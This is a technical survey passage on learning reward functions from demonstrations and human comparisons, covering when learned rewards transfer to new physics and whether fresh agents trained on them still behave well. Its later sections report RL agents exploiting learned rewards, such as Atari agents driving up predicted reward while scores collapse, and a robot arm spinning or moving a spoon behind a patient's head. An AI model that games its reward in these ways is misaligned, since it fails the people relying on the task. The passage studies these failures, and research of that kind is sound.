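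Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 point for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 point under the second reward, the same as under the first. On a grid with firm footing, the robot always moves straight, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

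A learned reward can be wrong even when the demonstrations come from real hardware, if the algorithm interprets them with a simulator. Suppose an expert operates the real door, and we can infer from the expert's occasional lapses that pushing is worth 1.8 points. An algorithm that assumes the door jams half the time could assign 0 points to opening and 3.6 to jamming, which average to 1.8. But the real door jams only 10% of the time, so under that reward pushing it is worth 0.36, less than the 0.5 for leaving the food outside. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, the standard methods cannot guarantee even a roughly correct reward.

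### What each kind of data can settle

Demonstrations have this weakness because they record what an expert chose, and the expert chose before knowing how the door would behave. Researchers usually model the expert as someone who always takes a best action, takes better actions more often (*Boltzmann-rational*), or balances reward against randomness (*maximum causal entropy*). Demonstrations cannot reveal S′-redistribution under any of these models, and neither can any other data computable from a *Q-function*, which gives the expected return of each action in each state.

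A person who compares clips sees the result as well as the choice. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues covers people who compare fragments of behaviour and make errors in the pattern of the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every transition that is possible in the simulator. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a score of zero. If P is the share of people who prefer the step, and the usual amount of noise applies, then

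R(s, a, s′) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If 88% of people prefer a clip of the door opening to an empty clip, opening is worth ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2 points. If people split evenly between a clip of the jam and an empty clip, the jam is worth 0. The reversed reward predicts the opposite shares, so a few dozen comparisons would probably rule it out, which no number of demonstrations could do.

Comparisons of whole trips narrow down the reward somewhat less. They cannot detect potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential, or changes to the reward for transitions that the robot cannot reach from its starting states. The shaping is harmless under new physics if the discount factor stays the same, so comparing whole trips would also reveal the reversed door scores.

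Error-free comparisons give only a ranking, which here is the open door first, food left outside second and a jam last. Scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 fit that ranking. With those scores, pushing is worth 0.3 in the simulator, less than the 0.5 for leaving the food outside, so the robot wrongly leaves it there. At the real door, pushing is worth 0.54, so the robot pushes, which is the right choice but only by luck.

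| Data from the simulator | What unlimited data leave open | Can they expose the reversed door scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states the expert visits | No |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy expert | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, unreachable transitions | No |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
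| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Some potential shaping, unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale, impossible transitions and, in some environments, everything except order | Yes, but not the size of the difference |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trips | At least scale, some potential shaping and unreachable transitions | Yes, but not the size of the difference |

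The advantage of fragment comparisons depends on people answering as the formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines that assumption. Researchers usually show two clips of equal length, so nobody compares a step with an empty clip, and a constant bonus for every step goes undetected.

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened in it, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They collected people's preferences in a grid-world driving task,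 and the regret model predicted those preferences better than the usual model, which adds up rewards.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward with the right optimal policies, but their proof covers only the environment in which people gave the preferences. It doesn't show that the reward will still be right after transfer. Regret depends on how good each action was in expectation, which S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. A viewer who judges decisions would be indifferent between a push that opened the door and an identical push that jammed it, since the decision was equally good both times. Such comparisons, like demonstrations, could not expose the reversed scores.

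Knox and colleagues collected human preferences on a task that involved no chance, so their data could not show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck affects the result. They suspect that people can do either, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. Teams that plan to use a reward under different physics therefore have a reason to ask annotators which outcome they prefer, rather than which robot acted more sensibly.

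### Events the simulator cannot produce

Every row of the table leaves out transitions that never occur in the simulator, but some of these may happen in the real world. The simulated door either opens or jams, while a real one might also swing back and injure someone. If the real door opens 88% of the time, jams 10% of the time and injures someone 2% of the time, and R subtracts 100 points for an injury, then pushing is worth 0.88 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.24 points, so the robot should leave the food outside.

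Even from perfect fragment comparisons, R̂ would learn only that opening is worth 2 and jamming 0. Its score for the injury would depend on how the algorithm extrapolates. If that score is 0, pushing is worth 1.76 and the robot pushes. Exact numerical scores from a person who never errs would not help either, because that person would have had no clip of the injury to score.

Combining kinds of data does not fill this gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each resolves something that the other does not. But none of the sources in the table provides information about impossible transitions, so no combination of them does either. The missing information has to come from an environment where the transition can occur, which is one reason to learn from several sets of dynamics. If designers anticipate the transition,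 they can also add it to the simulator and ask people about it.

In practice, the data probably leave more of the reward undetermined than the theorems suggest, because the theorems assume unlimited data. In a dataset of a few thousand comparisons, an event that the simulator produces once in a million steps will probably be missing, just as an impossible event would be.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

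Theorem 4.2 requires a reward that depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that S′-redistribution is impossible when the reward depends only on the current state and action, because there are no differences between next states to redistribute. Many algorithms restrict the reward in this way, so the strongest form of the result doesn't apply to them directly.

The restriction is a problem if the designers care about the result. An algorithm that can score only the push itself might learn that pushing is worth 1 point, which is correct on average in the simulator but depends on the simulator's odds of the door jamming. If the real door jams 90% of the time, pushing would be worth 0.2 under R, but the learned reward for pushing would still be 1 and the robot would keep pushing.

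Scoring only the state does not remove the ambiguity either. Suppose the robot receives its points one step later, for standing in front of an open or a jammed door. An expert in the simulator would still push whether the points were 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, so demonstrations still could not separate the two rewards. Skalse and Abate identify what remains in such cases as a form of potential shaping that uses the average potential of the next state. For a reward that depends on the state and action, the change is

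R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ(s′) under T_sim) − Φ(s)

The formula averages potentials using the simulator's odds, so the amount it adds and the amount it later subtracts cancel in the simulator but not necessarily elsewhere. With potentials of 2 for the open door, −2 for the jammed door and 0 elsewhere, the formula turns the correct scores into the reversed ones. The average potential after a push is zero in the simulator, so the formula adds nothing to the score for the push itself.

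### No guarantee is different from certain failure

The theorems prove that the feasible set contains a bad reward, but not that an algorithm will choose it. Most algorithms favour certain rewards, such as small or smooth ones, and this would rule out scores like −39 and 41.

A preference of this kind cannot restore a guarantee that covers every possible reward. If R and R̂ produce the same data, an algorithm with a fixed rule returns the same answer whichever of them is true, and that answer cannot be right for both. Skalse and Abate do allow that results may improve when the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards. The learned reward is then probably close to the true one, provided the simple candidates would produce different data. The door example does not meet that condition, because "2 for open, 0 for jammed" is as simple as its reverse. Choosing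 between them requires knowing that people want doors to open. An engineer could apply that knowledge at once to a table of scores, but not so easily to a neural network.

The theorems also assume finitely many states, full observation and an expert who behaves exactly as the algorithm expects. Real demonstrators rarely do, and Skalse and Abate show that this mismatch can itself cause errors. Experiments are needed to measure how often practical algorithms settle on a harmful candidate.

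Lazzati and Metelli propose acting cautiously when several candidate rewards fit the data. Their method picks the option whose lowest value under any candidate reward is highest. With the two rewards for the real door, pushing could be worth as little as 0.2 points, while leaving the food outside is worth 0.5 under both. The cautious robot therefore leaves the food outside. This avoids the worst case, but if R is the true reward, the robot gets 1.3 points less than it could have, the same shortfall as a robot that maximizes R̂.

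## When does a learned reward carry over to new physics?

The negative results about transfer assume that all the data come from one set of dynamics and that the algorithm may return any reward that fits. Researchers have found guarantees by dropping one of these assumptions, either collecting demonstrations under several sets of dynamics or restricting the form of the reward.

### A separate place for shaping

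*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts the reward. It trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. Training repeats four steps:

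1. Run the policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on that reward.

Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's optimal output is one half everywhere, so f equals the expert's log π(a | s). If f can be any function of state and action, it ends up measuring how typical each action is of the expert in the simulator. If the expert always passes a wall on the left, the algorithm learns to reward going left, even where the wall has moved and the left side is blocked.

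Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb whatever depends on the expert's route. This leaves g to score the states themselves, and engineers transfer only g. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and every action has one certain result, perfect training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant. It also makes the other network, h, equal to the return that the expert can still expect from each state, plus a constant.

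The proof requires the dynamics to be *decomposable*, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. A robot that can always wait or move to a neighbouring place usually meets this condition, because each place is then linked to its neighbours.

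Links ensure that any state-only reward that fits the demonstrations matches the true one up to a constant. Such a reward differs from the true one by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Neither reward depends on the action, so the difference can't either, and all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. Because links connect all the states in the environment, the potential is the same everywhere, and the shaping adds only a constant.

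### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new dynamics. When the reward also depended on the action, the policy did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

In the next test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. A wall forced it to go around on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only reward reliably produced policies that reached the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

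The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs, then applied the retraining test. These are average scores on the true reward over five runs:

| Policy on the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained there on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained there on the state-only adversarial reward | 130.3 |
| Trained there on a state-only reward from an older method that classifies whole trips | −43.4 |
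| Copied from the healthy ant by imitation | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. The learned reward had therefore captured something about moving forwards, not only the original gait. But the ant scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Either the learned reward was partly wrong or it was harder to learn from, and the scores don't show which.

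Restricting the reward to the state also worsens imitation before transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, imitation scored 891.9 with the state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on the action.

Later attempts had mixed results. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, reports that its researchers could not match the published score on the disabled ant. *oIRL* (2020) reports an average score of 134.3 for adversarial IRL on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice as long.

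Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce the amount of new experience the method needs by making it *off-policy*, meaning that it reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy instead of learning only from the current one. This version solved the altered maze, though its results varied widely between runs, but it failed to relearn walking on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths in the original test may have made relearning easier, and calls for tests on more body shapes.

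Zhang and colleagues blame the training algorithm instead. Off-policy algorithms reuse experience from policies that differ from the current one. Correcting for this mismatch makes the updates noisier, and they argue that the noise spoils the learned reward. They recommend learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm and retraining with an off-policy one. In three maze transfers and two ant transfers, policies trained this way performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Using the on-policy algorithm for both stages gave worse results, even though the reward was learned the same way. Part of the shortfall in earlier tests was therefore probably a capability gap.

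### When is one environment enough?

Zhang and colleagues also criticize decomposability as too restrictive and hard to check. They propose a condition on the matrix P, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

I is the identity matrix, |S| is the number of states, and the rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions. Nobody knows P for a complicated environment, so Zhang and colleagues model it as a random matrix. They prove that, as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others cluster around 1. The condition therefore holds with high probability, even with a limited number of obstacles. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this result.

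Neither condition is enough when actions have uncertain results, because shaping can't be detected from demonstrations if every action leads to the same *average* potential. With the simulated door that jams half the time, for example, potentials of 2 and −2 reversed the scores without changing the demonstrations. Suppose the robot can also wait at the door and always returns there after a delivery or a failed push. Every state is then linked to every other and P passes the rank test, but the reversed scores still fit the demonstrations.

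P does not reveal the problem because it averages over the expert's actions, while the ambiguity depends on how the actions differ. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) cites a test that compares actions. It subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of one reference action, stacks the differences and requires the stacked matrix to have rank |S| − 1. At that rank, only a constant potential has the same average over next states under every action. The door fails the test because its four states require rank 3 and its rank is 2. Randomly drawn dynamics with several actions almost always pass, which fits the success of the 16-state experiment.

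### Two experts with the same reward

Some rewards have to depend on the action, for example because an abrupt turn uses more battery. Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics can then replace the restriction to states. The door shows how. Suppose the expert makes occasional mistakes, so that the share of pushes reveals how much more pushing is worth than leaving the food outside. Write x for the score of an open door and y for that of a jammed one, and fix the score for leaving the food at 0.5. In the simulator, the expert pushes 62% of the time, which implies

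0.5x + 0.5y = 1

A second expert, with the same reward and the same tendency to err, works at a door that jams only 10% of the time. This expert pushes 79% of the time, which implies

0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8

Only x = 2 and y = 0 satisfy both equations, so the reversed scores no longer fit.

Rolland and colleagues extend this idea to any finite environment. They assume maximum causal entropy experts, who balance reward against randomness. Every reward that fits one such expert has the form

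r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′))

λ sets the amount of randomness, and v can be any list of numbers, one for each state. Two experts give two such formulas for the same r. Setting them equal produces one equation for each action in each state, with 2|S| unknowns. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

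The test is easy to run when the dynamics are known. In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions each, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped also passed, as did a single grid in which the two experts had different discount factors.

In some environments, demonstrations cannot fully identify the reward, however many experts provide them. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, meaning one that the agent's actions cannot affect, such as the weather. A reward bonus for sunshine does not change the agent's decisions, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. The bonus is also harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the weather.

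Rolland and colleagues give a milder condition for transfer to a single target environment. The reward carries over if observing another expert in that environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. On a windy grid with 400 states, the researchers could not identify the reward, but experts under four wind distributions were enough to train optimal policies for other winds.

### How different do the two environments have to be?

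A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the experts' exact policies are known. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can pass the test and still be almost useless as a pair. If the second door jammed 49% of the time instead of 10%, its equation would be 0.51x + 0.49y = 1.02, and in theory the two equations would still have a single solution. But the second expert would push 62.7% of the time with the right scores and 61.8% with the reversed ones, and it would take roughly ten thousand demonstrations to tell these rates apart. When the door jams 10% of the time, the rates are 79% and 43%, so a few dozen demonstrations would be enough.

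Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a more extreme case with two states and two actions. The learned reward is the exact negative of the true one, yet both experts look almost optimal under it because their actions hardly affect which state they end up in. The example passes the rank test, but in a third environment, where actions do matter, the reversed reward produces a policy that loses about 4.8 points of return, with each step in the good state worth one point.

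Their replacement for the rank test is an angle. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave its demonstrations unaffected form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane through the origin. *Principal angles* measure how far two such subspaces point in different directions. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant is invisible in every environment. The next one, θ, is what matters for two experts:

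loss after transfer ≤ ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

ε̂ is the most that either expert falls short of the best possible result under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The bound covers transfer to any dynamics on the same states and actions. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large, so "sufficiently different" depends on how precisely the demonstrations pin down the reward.

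With only one expert, the guarantee is local:

loss after transfer ≤ (2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²(θ_max)

D is the greatest distance between two rewards that the algorithm could return, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the expert's dynamics and the target's. More demonstrations shrink ε̂ but don't affect the term with D, which stays small only if the target's physics is close to the expert's, and this requirement can be very strict. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound sin(θ_max) by the change in the transition matrix multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and by the square root of |S|/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. On a 100-square grid with four moves and a discount factor of 0.99, the change is multiplied by 495, so the bound becomes uninformative once the change, measured by its largest singular value, exceeds about 0.002.

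These are worst-case guarantees with very large constants. For the usual model of a noisy expert, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/[τ(1 − γ)]), where R is the largest possible reward, τ is the strength of the preference for randomness, and γ is the discount factor. If R and τ are both 1 and γ is only 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. The bound is therefore too loose to guide how many demonstrations to collect, but the angle did predict the direction of the results in an experiment. Two experts crossed a grid with the wind from different directions, and the researchers varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, which ranged from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind widened the angle, and the learned rewards then transferred better both to a new wind direction and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

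### Choosing the next environment

If some pairs of environments are far more informative than others, a laboratory should choose its environments deliberately. It can often change a floor surface or an object's weight easily, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing environments from a fixed list of available dynamics.

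The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. It measures the information that an environment provides by how strongly the expert's best policy there would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. If a change would leave the policy as it was, demonstrations in that environment say nothing about it. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

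1. *Warm-up.* Ask the expert for demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, and repeat the cycle until the estimated weights are roughly right.
2. *Information gain.* For each set of dynamics, compare the information it would add with the information already collected, and find the combination of weights for which this ratio is largest.
3. *Choice.* Request the next demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest gain.
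4. *Update.* Fit the weights to all the demonstrations so far, and return to step 2.

Suppose the data already contain 100 units of information about the penalty for collisions but only 2 about the penalty for jamming a door. A slippery floor would add 10 units about collisions, so the ratio of new to existing information is 0.1. A stiffer door would add only 1 unit about jams, but its ratio is 0.5, so the algorithm selects the stiffer door.

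Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the worst loss across the available dynamics. After the warm-up, this bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, so adding redundant environments does not slow later learning.

For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. This term covers combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but affect no choice in any listed one. For example, if every door on the list jams half the time, more demonstrations at those doors cannot separate the reversed scores from the correct ones, because that requires a different list.

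The experiments compared this algorithm with simpler ways of collecting 100 demonstrations. In one of them, the researchers trained on ten random environments of uneven similarity and then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen ones:

| How the method chose environments | Worst loss (×100) |
|---|---|
| Information gain from the start, no warm-up | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 13.63 |
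| An earlier method that targets environments where the current reward should do worst | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 24.36 |

When all ten environments were equally different from one another, taking turns did nearly as well as choosing, with a loss of 3.15 compared with 2.86. When the environments were equivalent, the choice made no difference.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came on a set of 100 random mazes, where choosing mazes by information gain did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. This result came from the version without a warm-up, which the theorem does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another.

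### Averaging the rewards that fit

Sometimes engineers have to act without being able to collect more data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the *centroid*, the average of all the rewards that fit the data. Return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the smallest average loss across the candidates. The set of candidates is infinite, and the average depends on the limits placed on it. They choose limits that favour no policy in advance, and show that the obvious choice, capping every reward between −1 and 1, favours some policies.

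With these limits, the average has a simple formula. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid gives 1 point for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. For a maximum causal entropy expert it is, apart from scale,

R̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Engineers can estimate either one by counting how often the expert took each action, without a simulator or a model of the dynamics.

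But adversarial IRL also produces log π(a | s) when nothing separates the goal from the route, and Fu and colleagues added h to avoid this. In their own simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow controls on a 10-by-10 grid, so that "left" moved the agent right. When the agent planned with the centroid, it tried to repeat the expert's commands in the squares the expert had visited, although the commands now had the opposite effect. The centroid may be a fair compromise between the candidate rewards if the demonstrations are the only information, but it is a poor way to preserve a goal such as reaching a particular square.

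At the jamming door, the centroid rewards pushing because the expert pushed. The robot would correctly keep pushing at a real door that jammed 10% of the time, but it would also keep pushing at one that jammed 90% of the time, where it shouldn't. The method that maximizes the worst case would leave the food outside at both doors.

### From small grids to robots

The guarantees for several experts apply only to environments with the same states and actions. They don't cover a robot with a new arm or one whose camera represents the same pavement differently, because the learned reward must still identify each state after transfer. The ant experiments avoid this problem by giving the reward the simulator's measurements before and after the change.

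Most of the theory also assumes a finite number of states. Rolland and colleagues' windy grid had 400 states, but a walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The ant also has continuous states, but the multi-expert bounds do not apply to it.

Requiring known features is a strong assumption. Villin and colleagues gave every combination of state and action its own weight. This can represent any reward on a 49-square maze, but it is impossible for camera images, where someone has to choose the features. If none of the chosen features distinguishes an open door from a jammed one, no choice of environments will recover the difference. Villin and colleagues suggest taking features from the last layer of a neural network but leave this to future work.

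The assumption that the expert acts optimally may be the hardest to meet outside simulation. In these experiments, the researchers computed the expert's policy from the true reward, so it adapted perfectly to every change in physics. A person who steers a delivery robot on ice for the first time will brake too late, and the algorithm may infer a preference for speed from the mistake. Both Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, but with an extra error that grows with the imperfection. The experts must also share one reward, although people may well care more about safety on ice than on dry concrete.

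The transfer experiments described here ran on random matrices, grids, mazes and simulated ants, not on physical robots. A laboratory could try the two-expert idea on hardware by recording practised operators on two floor surfaces with very different grip, learning one reward from both sets of recordings and retraining on a third surface. Operators could also demonstrate the task in several simulators with different settings, much as domain randomization varies the physics for a policy. That would be cheaper, but if none of the simulators models how a tyre deforms, any part of the reward that matters only when tyres deform would remain unknown.

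## Does a learned reward still work when a new agent is trained on it?

The transfer theorems assume that a learned reward R̂ works in the environment it came from, but many learned rewards fail even there. If a fresh agent trained on R̂ behaves badly in the original simulator, the same behaviour on a real robot is no evidence about transfer. Engineers who don't first test R̂ on a fresh agent in the simulator may correct friction and camera noise when the reward is at fault.

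The fault is easy to miss because most methods train the reward and a policy together. In preference learning, the current policy produces clips, people compare some of them, the comparisons update R̂, and the policy trains on the updated R̂. When the policy finds a loophole, it appears in the next clips, and people can correct R̂ through their next comparisons. A good final policy shows that this sequence of corrections worked, but not that another agent trained only on the final R̂ would behave the same way.

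### Rewards that suit only their first agent

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, froze the best learned reward for each game and trained new agents on it from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. They found that agents kept exploiting the reward in this way only when it was frozen, because otherwise new labels corrected it.

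McKinney and colleagues looked for reasons a learned reward can fail when a new agent is trained on it. They call the agent that trains while the reward is being learned the *sampler*, and the new agent the *relearner*. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, they used 2,000 labelled comparisons in every run and varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer sampler training improved the samplers' performance but worsened the relearners'. A team that judged its reward by the sampler's performance, as most published work had done, would therefore have chosen a setting that produced worse relearners.

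The researchers think that a well-practised sampler produces mostly clips of good running, so R̂ learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running. It gets little data on stumbling, which is how every new agent begins. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and in a small grid world, giving the sampler extra practice did not harm the relearners in the same way.

A second experiment compared two designs for the reward model R̂: a single network and the average of five. The agent lived on a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, joined by a gap two cells wide, and earned points for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and a network's scores there were close to arbitrary. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.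 With the average of five, every relearner at least matched its sampler, because the other four networks dilute a falsely high score from one. The samplers performed about equally well under both designs, so their performance would not have revealed the difference.

Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same problem. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, which amounted to a retraining test at each step. Newer ones, including adversarial IRL, save computing time by improving the policy only slightly between reward changes. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new agents on the final rewards from one of these newer methods, in the same simulated environments as the expert's demonstrations. The four-legged ant ended with a negative score, and three other walking robots stopped improving well below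 the expert's level.

They then changed how the reward was learned. They trained the discriminator on the behaviour of all earlier policies instead of only the latest, trained several discriminators and policies in parallel, and occasionally reset a policy to random so that the reward would also work for untrained agents. New agents now did much better, though some still learned slowly. To speed them up, they added potential shaping, using an evolutionary search that ran for 300 generations and favoured shaping that made new agents learn fastest. This improved results further in every environment. On the ant, scores were thousands of points higher than with the original method.

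Potential shaping does not change which policy is best, so it improved results by closing the capability gap. Some rewards that fail the retraining test are therefore hard to learn from rather than wrong. The search needs so much practice that it is feasible only in a simulator. Its benefit carried over when the researchers replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones, and when they changed the lengths of its limbs.

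### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

The usual check on a preference model is whether it predicts comparisons that it did not train on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how little this can guarantee. They learned rewards for three simulated robot-arm tasks from 52,326 comparisons each. For every task they then trained one set of policies on R̂ and another on the true reward, for a million steps each:

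| Task | Accuracy of R̂ on new comparisons | Success when trained on R̂ | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from R̂ ranking policies in the wrong order, not from poor training. In all three tasks, R̂ scored the policies trained on it higher than the successful ones. On feeding, the policies trained on R̂ scored 277 and the successful ones scored 124.

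The feeding task shows how this can happen. In nearly all the clips, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. If it starts 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, its signed position falls from +20 to 0 as it reaches the mouth. A reward for reducing the distance to the mouth and a reward for reducing the signed position agree on every such clip. They disagree once the spoon passes the head, because at −20 it is farther from the mouth but its signed position is lower. R̂ rewarded something close to reducing the signed position, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

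In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly associated with high reward in the training data, so the robot got a large score by spinning much faster than in any training clip. R̂ could correctly rank an ordinary folded arm below a successful reach and still give the spinning arm the highest score. Comparisons drawn from the same source as the training data could not reveal the error, because none of them contained a spinning arm. The problem also occurs on physical robots. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that policies trained on a reward computed from video took the wrong object in 24% of trials on a physical robot, compared with 8% before that training.

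Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task, where performance rose almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and velocities. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on. When R̂ had no information about the food on the spoon, which is a relevant input, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information. A reward model may therefore need sensors that the policy can do without, so a robot's own cameras may be enough to train its policy but not to learn R̂.

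Chance also affects which feature a reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid tasks with misleading correlations. In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the clips show the agent walking to the goal and stopping, still water coincides with success, and R̂ may reward standing still anywhere. In a version with lava on the grid, ordinary preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the right goal and others the wrong one.

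Their remedy is to choose the clips that should reduce uncertainty about R̂ the most and rank them all. It raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The researchers describe the statistical evidence across tasks as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on a task that involved walking to a particular door. Still, the spread between runs is a reason to repeat the reward learning several times, not only the policy training.

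### Wrong features that do no harm

A reward can depend on the wrong feature and still train a good agent. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a grid world in which the goal, a coloured square, appears at random in one of two corners. The reward model was trained on the true reward for each step of an expert's runs, so its labels contained no errors. When the agent reaches the goal, it covers the square, which disappears from the image. The reward model learned to use this as a shortcut, giving 1 point if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise.

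The researchers found the shortcut by measuring which pixels affected the output, and confirmed it with edited images. When they erased the goal, R̂ gave about 1 point even though the agent had not reached it. When they put a goal in both corners, reaching one left the other visible, so R̂ gave about 0 for success and slightly less than 0 for everything else. These numbers were wrong, but success still scored highest, and new agents trained on R̂ did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The shortcut would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because an agent trained on R̂ would go straight to that object.

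The same study trained reward models on two Atari games. In Seaquest, R̂ relied mainly on the score display, which changes the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step late, so it was no use for predicting the reward, and R̂ relied on the position of the ball instead. These are the returns of fresh agents in each game, with the display visible and hidden:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on R̂ |
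|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |

Hiding the display made the learned reward in Seaquest much noisier, but agents trained on it lost only 24% of their return. Agents trained on the true reward lost 47%, so hiding the display evidently made the game harder to learn for other reasons. In Breakout, the learned reward relied on a sensible feature and still gave the right output without the display, but agents trained on it earned less than half the return of those trained on the true reward. Inspecting features is useful for finding shortcuts to test, but here it did not predict which reward would train the better agent.

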